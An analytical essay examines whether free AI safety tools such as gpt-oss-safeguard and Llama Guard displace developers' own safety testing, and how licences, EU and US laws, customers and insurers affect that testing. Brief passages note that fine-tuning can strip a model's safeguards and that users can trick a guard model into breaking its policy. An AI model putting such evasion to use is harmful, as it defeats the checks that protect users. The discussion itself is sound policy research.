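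Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer might reasonably see no need to test whether they survive it. It is more useful to test what the model can do afterwards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results may make it harder to justify releasing the model, so a developer may prefer not to know.

Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. The research is risky, and at best it produces a safeguard that holds for a while. It's also hard to trace who is using a downloaded model, or to decide who is responsible when several companies have modified it. So if someone uses a model to write a letter that convinces a tenant to pay a fake landlord, the model's developer will probably never hear about it.

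The earlier numerical example, where one more unit of work costs 1 and is worth 3 − s/5 once s units are in place, shows why cheaper tools may do little to change this. If only a tenth of the harm falls on the developer, one more unit is worth 0.3 − s/50 to it. The developer does no work at a cost of 1, and still does none if a free kit halves the cost. The kit would have to cut the cost by more than 70 percent before the developer did any. An observer might wrongly conclude that the kit had made the developer complacent, even though the developer would have done no work without it.

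A developer that has publicly promised to test for certain dangers has something to lose if it doesn't. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, although most such efforts remain voluntary.

Li and colleagues tried to create another motive by ranking models on safety and capability together. With capability x and safety y, each between 0 and 1, a model's overall score is

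1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

Under this formula, a developer gains more by improving whichever is weaker, capability or safety. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety, which gives it 0.64 overall. Raising capability to a perfect 1.0 adds less than 0.01, while raising safety to 0.6 adds about 0.07. This incentive works only if developers care about their ranking, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it changed any developer's behaviour.

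A lack of resources is more likely to matter for companies that adapt open-weight models. Suppose the tenants' company fine-tunes one on a few thousand housing cases. Casper and colleagues point out that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model. The original developer's test results may then no longer apply, and the company may not realise it. If it does, it can rerun a free suite such as libra-eval at little cost, and it has good reason to, because its own customers will use the model.

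## Can tool design, terms or law keep developers' own work in place?

If the tenants' company fine-tunes a model and skips those tests, nobody will stop it. The maker of a free tool could try to prevent this by designing the tool not to run until the developer has done some work of its own. A licence or a law could also require that work, as could a customer who refuses to buy without seeing results.

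### A guard model without a policy

Llama Guard comes with fourteen categories, so a developer can install it without deciding what its product should refuse. OpenAI's guard model has no built-in categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum writing a policy on posts about cheating in the game.

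Suppose the tenants' company wants to stop its chatbot from giving careless court deadlines. An engineer writes a policy saying that a reply is a violation if it states a deadline without naming the court and the event the deadline runs from, and that general explanations of procedure are safe. Mozilla.ai's software library does the rest by giving the guard model this policy as standing instructions and adding a request to end with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", as its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes. If the chatbot drafts the reply "You have 14 days to file your defence", the guard should return "VIOLATION", because the reply names neither a court nor an event.

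The policy still misses some wrong deadlines. If the chatbot writes that the tenant has 14 days from the date printed on the notice, but the period actually starts when the notice arrives, the reply passes. To catch that mistake, the policy would have to list the correct deadlines, and someone who knows housing law would have to supply them. An engineer who had installed Llama Guard might never have noticed this gap. So a tool that needs a policy can lead developers to do more policy work, but the pressure is weak because the guard will run even if the policy is two careless sentences.

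A careful policy doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which several policies applied to each message at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3 percent of messages, and the smaller one for 43.6 percent. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If there were five policies and errors on each were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get all five right for only 47 percent of messages. As with any guard, the tenants' company would have to check the verdicts on its own messages.

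The developer also has to decide what happens after a safety tool flags a message. OpenAI faces at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*. One concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to court filings in that case, hundreds of messages were flagged for self-harm, but ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted anyone. If the filings are right, better detection alone would not have helped.

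### Ready-made policies

A developer can use OpenAI's guard without writing a policy. OpenAI says the guard will also apply policies that developers "draw from other sources", and it has since published some itself. In March 2026 it released six policies for products that teenagers use, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation that advised on the policies, as saying that many developers are "starting from scratch".

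If Torney is right, most of these developers were doing little policy work that free policies could displace. A two-person company making a homework app would probably have written nothing about body image, and now it can have a policy that specialists reviewed. Work would be displaced if a company that was about to ask teachers and teenagers what goes wrong in its app pasted in the six policies instead.

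OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* also advises developers to run a changed policy on a matching set of test examples before releasing it. This is good advice, but the examples can't test rules that developers add. If the homework company adds a rule against writing a pupil's coursework, OpenAI's examples can only show whether the edit has damaged the original policy. The advice also doesn't apply to a company that pastes in the policies unchanged, so OpenAI asks the least of developers who do the least work of their own.

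There is one documented case of a ready-made policy leading to new policy work. everyone.ai, which also advised OpenAI, reports that the project and its own research inspired it to write a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusive relationships or overreliance. But everyone.ai already studied how AI affects children, and Cohen and Levinthal would expect such an organisation to build on what it was given much more than the homework company would.

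A tool maker could go further than a blank policy by shipping a template that won't run until the developer has added, say, twenty labelled messages from its own product. An engineer in a hurry could ask a chatbot to invent the messages, and anyone can remove the check if the model is open-weight. Still, most people keep the default settings, and even invented messages might prompt a question or two. Nobody seems to have tested this. A fairly cheap test would be to give half of a group of developers the finished policies and the other half a template with gaps, then compare how many product-specific failures each half finds.

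### The warning about false security

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, critics worried mostly about attackers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, a Fortune article, reported experts' concern that the release might give companies a false sense of security, because attackers can practise on a private copy of an open-weight guard. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that releasing such models openly "can help attackers as well as defenders".

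This argument is about how much protection the tool gives, and it bears on displacement only indirectly, through companies that overestimate that protection. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, came closest of anyone in the article to predicting displacement. He feared that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would end up "short-circuiting broader investigations" into what different sectors need.

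OpenAI's representatives responded by referring Fortune to the announcement and the technical report. Those documents list two limitations: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and the model is slow and expensive to run on everything. Neither addresses Krueger's concern, but one test in the technical report supports it. In that test, a developer forbade the model to write a certain phrase and users tried to trick it into doing so. The smaller guard model resisted 44 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the ordinary model it was made from. The test measured chat, which isn't the guard's job, so it only hints at how easily an attacker could get the guard to ignore its policy.

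ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools and worked on the release, had already addressed a point like Thickstun's at the launch. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that users bring their own policy, so they "don’t have to adopt OpenAI’s rules and standards". That's true, but ROOST isn't a neutral party. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set ROOST up, and that it aims to supply policy templates so that smaller platforms needn't start from nothing. OpenAI later released its teen policies through ROOST's community. A small developer is free to write its own rules, but if it doesn't, OpenAI's are readily available.

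Other experts in the Fortune article thought the release was worthwhile. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said determined attackers get through anyway, so it makes sense to share a tool that stops the less determined ones. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute thought it would help small enterprises that couldn't have trained such a model themselves. The tool doesn't displace a classifier at those enterprises, but it could still displace the testing they would have done without it.

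### What the guides advise and the licences require

Tool makers are clear that developers still have work to do. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own use case. It recommends that they write a content policy, recruit red-teamers from varied backgrounds, have subject experts judge the replies and repeat the tests regularly. It also explains that nobody else can settle the policy for them, because it involves trading safety against usefulness. If a developer bans help with scams, for example, letting its chatbot explain how a Ponzi scheme works would make the product a little less safe, while refusing would make it a little less useful.

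Meta's advice on testing is less consistent. Meta's *Developer Use Guide* resources page mentions that developers could build private benchmarks, then argues for standardised tests and recommends public ones in the meantime. As a baseline policy, it offers a list of thirteen harms from the industry group MLCommons, which is Llama Guard's list without code interpreter abuse. But Meta's documentation for its Llama 4 models, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, recommends a dedicated evaluation set for each use case and safety testing tailored to the application before deployment. The tenants' company could follow the first page by running three public benchmarks, without testing how its chatbot answers questions about court deadlines.

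According to the same documentation, one aim of Llama 4's safety training is "reducing the workload needed to deploy safe AI systems", so Meta intends some displacement. That is reasonable for work that Meta can do once for everybody, such as training a model to refuse to help with weapons.

None of this advice is binding. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company that builds a product on Llama to include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama", but it doesn't require any testing. The user is "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is appropriate and takes on the risks of using it. Putting legal responsibility on developers should encourage testing, but only among those that expect to be sued and have something to lose.

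The licence also incorporates a list of prohibited uses, Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, which forbids developers to hide known dangers of their system from users. This clause may discourage testing, because a company that tests its chatbot and finds that it gets one deadline in ten wrong must tell users, a duty it could have avoided by never testing. Requiring companies to disclose what a reasonable test would have found would remove the advantage of not testing, though someone would have to define a reasonable test.

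OpenAI's terms require even less. The two-sentence *Usage Policy* for its gpt-oss models, which also applies to the guard models, requires only that users obey the law. OpenAI recommends using the guards to classify content and not as chatbots, but it evidently doesn't count on people following that recommendation, because it also tested how the guards behave as chatbots.

Stricter terms would still be hard to enforce. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because its teddy bear's answers came from OpenAI's own service. Meta can terminate a Llama licence, but it would first have to find out that a company running the model on its own server had skipped its tests. It would then have to go to court over a product that earns Meta nothing.

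### Which laws reach a small developer

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the companies that give safety tools away, not those that download them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

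By a rough calculation, training Llama 4 Scout took less than half the computing needed to reach the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Scout has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the tenants' company fine-tuned Scout on 5,000 housing cases of 2,000 tokens each, it would add about one four-millionth of that. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.

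The AI Act requires reporting commitments to reflect a provider's size and capacity. Under the code, small and mid-sized companies that cross the threshold may therefore be excused from some reporting, but they still have to assess their model's risks.

Another exception, open to providers of any size, is more relevant to free tools because it lets one model's assessment substitute for another's. Signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators, but according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, they don't have to if their model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories needn't publish summaries of their safety reports for a similarly safe model.

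To use the exception, a provider has to know the reference model well, show on benchmarks that its own model is no more capable in the relevant respects, and foresee no new route to harm. The exception allows outsourcing, but its conditions seem sensible because the provider must still do enough work to show that evidence about the reference model applies to its own. It can usually do this when the reference model is one of its own earlier models, and perhaps when it is another company's open-weight model, but it can hardly do so with a rival's closed model.

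California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as Scout took. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Only those that also have annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. HubSpot has that much revenue, but the law doesn't cover it because it builds on OpenAI's models.

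New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a different threshold, spending of more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law gives the tenants' company or any of the toy makers a reason to do any testing.

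The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a product does, not on its maker's size. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The tenants' chatbot probably isn't high-risk, since the Act's category for justice concerns tools that courts and similar bodies use. A version that helped a city decide who gets housing benefit would be high-risk, even if ten people built it.

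The maker of a high-risk system has to test it before sale against measures chosen in advance, and keep a technical file that includes dated and signed test reports. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified version of the file. Installing Llama Guard could count as a way to reduce risk, but it wouldn't produce a test report on housing benefit decisions. For most high-risk uses, though, the company picks its own measures and assesses its own compliance, so a careless company could test its system on an easy public benchmark and sign the report.

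These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 licence | Anyone who uses the models | Neither a safety tool nor a test |
| gpt-oss usage policy | Anyone who uses the models | Obeying the law |
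| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | Test results, partly borrowed if a similar model has passed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Published results if revenue exceeds $500 million, otherwise basic facts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and assessments |
| EU high-risk duties | Makers of systems for listed uses, from December 2027 | Signed reports of tests on the product itself |

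None of the laws treats a guard model as sufficient by itself. That matters because the model by Laufer and colleagues implies that a legal minimum makes displacement more likely if the tool counts towards it. The more immediate problem is that until December 2027 almost nothing in the table requires smaller developers to test.

### Customers and insurers

Customers can ask for evidence long before a law requires it. The housing charity in the earlier example asked only for a visible safeguard, and total protection fell from 10 units to 5. The charity could instead test every chatbot on fifty tenancy questions that it keeps private, and recommend only the chatbots whose results correspond to 10 units of protection.

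With a guard worth 4 units, the company then has to do 6 units of its own work instead of 1. In the numerical example, where it bears half the harm, the 5 extra units cost it 5 and save it 3.75 in complaints and lost customers, so it will do the work if the charity's recommendation is worth more than the remaining 1.25. The company can still use the guard for whatever it does well, because the charity measures total protection. However, the charity has to write the fifty questions and keep replacing them, or companies will start preparing for those questions and neglect the rest.

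Insurers face the same choice between asking about safeguards and asking for results. Asking about safeguards can mislead them, as a cyber insurance dispute shows. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that this protected only the firewall. An insurer that asks an AI developer whether it has a guard model could likewise be told yes when the model covers only part of the developer's system.

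Insurance for AI products is still developing. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the developer, which should encourage testing, but a company with ten employees and no savings couldn't pay a large claim anyway. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead offers cover tied to a standard that requires new technical tests at least every quarter, which rewards results. It is unknown whether its customers test more than they would have without the cover, and those that sign up may well have been testing already.

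### Bonus points for secure code

A small experiment with students comes closer to isolating the effect of a reward. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Each team built a multiplayer Android game over a semester. Eight teams could earn a bonus for reducing the security issues that three free scanners found in their code, while the other six could earn an equal bonus for general code quality. The bonus was up to 20 points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise a student's mark by one grade. Nobody received money, although the paper's subtitle mentions micropayments.

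Both groups received the security reports, so they had the same free tool and differed only in whether anyone rewarded them for acting on its findings. The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 issues per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.034), but not after the researchers adjusted for project stage and whether the code ran on the phone or on the server.

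Another reason for caution is that the gap between the groups seems to have opened in the first of the course's three stages, when neither group could earn a bonus. The paper's regression results imply that by the end of that stage, teams in the security group averaged about 18 issues in their server code, against 56 in the other group. The relative gap in issues per line hardly changed when the bonus became available. Students knew from the start that a security bonus was coming, so they may have been careful early on. But the two groups also had mostly different instructors, and stronger students in the security group would have produced the same pattern.

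The way Rass and colleagues calculated the bonus has a lesson for anyone who wants to pay for test results. It depended on improvement:

points = 10 × (1 − new issues per line / old issues per line)

with a minimum of zero. A team that went from 0.10 issues per line to 0.05 earned 5 points, while one that stayed at 0.01 throughout earned nothing. An insurer that cut its premiums on this basis would reward a developer for starting badly. The researchers saw no obvious sign that teams had planted issues to fix later, though the students didn't know the exact formula.

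Rass and colleagues acknowledge that scanner counts are also only a proxy for security. A guard model's benchmark score would be a similar proxy. The experiment is at best weak evidence that developers use a free tool more when somebody rewards the results, though it fits what Deng and colleagues heard from practitioners about the influence of stakeholders.

### Developers who give up

Demands for evidence cost small companies proportionately more. If an outside test costs $30,000, a company with sales of $10 million spends 0.3 percent of its sales on it. If the tenants' chatbot brings in $150,000 a year, the same test takes 20 percent of that revenue, and the company may close the chatbot instead. For general-purpose models, the AI Act's preamble calls for simplified compliance that isn't so expensive that it discourages small companies.

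A rule can look better than it is when some developers respond by withdrawing their products. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers each do 10 units of their own safety work and 80 do none. Suppose a new law requires at least 5 units from each developer, and half of the 80 do the minimum while the other half withdraw their products. Developers' own safety work doubles from 200 units to 400, and the average per remaining developer is 6.7 units, up from 2 across all 100. Neither figure includes the effects on users of the 40 withdrawn products. Some are better off without a chatbot that nobody had tested. Others will take their questions to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested on housing law, or will ask no one and miss the deadline.

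The 40 that leave may not be the worst, either. A careful company with a part-time housing lawyer and no investors could be unable to afford the test, while a careless but wealthy one pays for it and stays. Subsidised testing would help the careful company more than an exemption, which would also remove its reason to test. A shared set of tenancy questions that regulators and customers all accepted would help too, because the company would have to prove itself only once.

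At least one company has clearly withheld a release because of regulation. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Llama 4 terms reproduced on Microsoft's page still deny companies based in the EU the right to use such models. Meta is a large developer, and its complaint was mostly about data protection rather than safety testing. But Llama Guard 4 is also a multimodal model under the Llama 4 licence, so the exclusion seems to cover it too. If so, a ten-person company in Vienna could not use Meta's newest free guard model and would have to choose an older one or another maker's.
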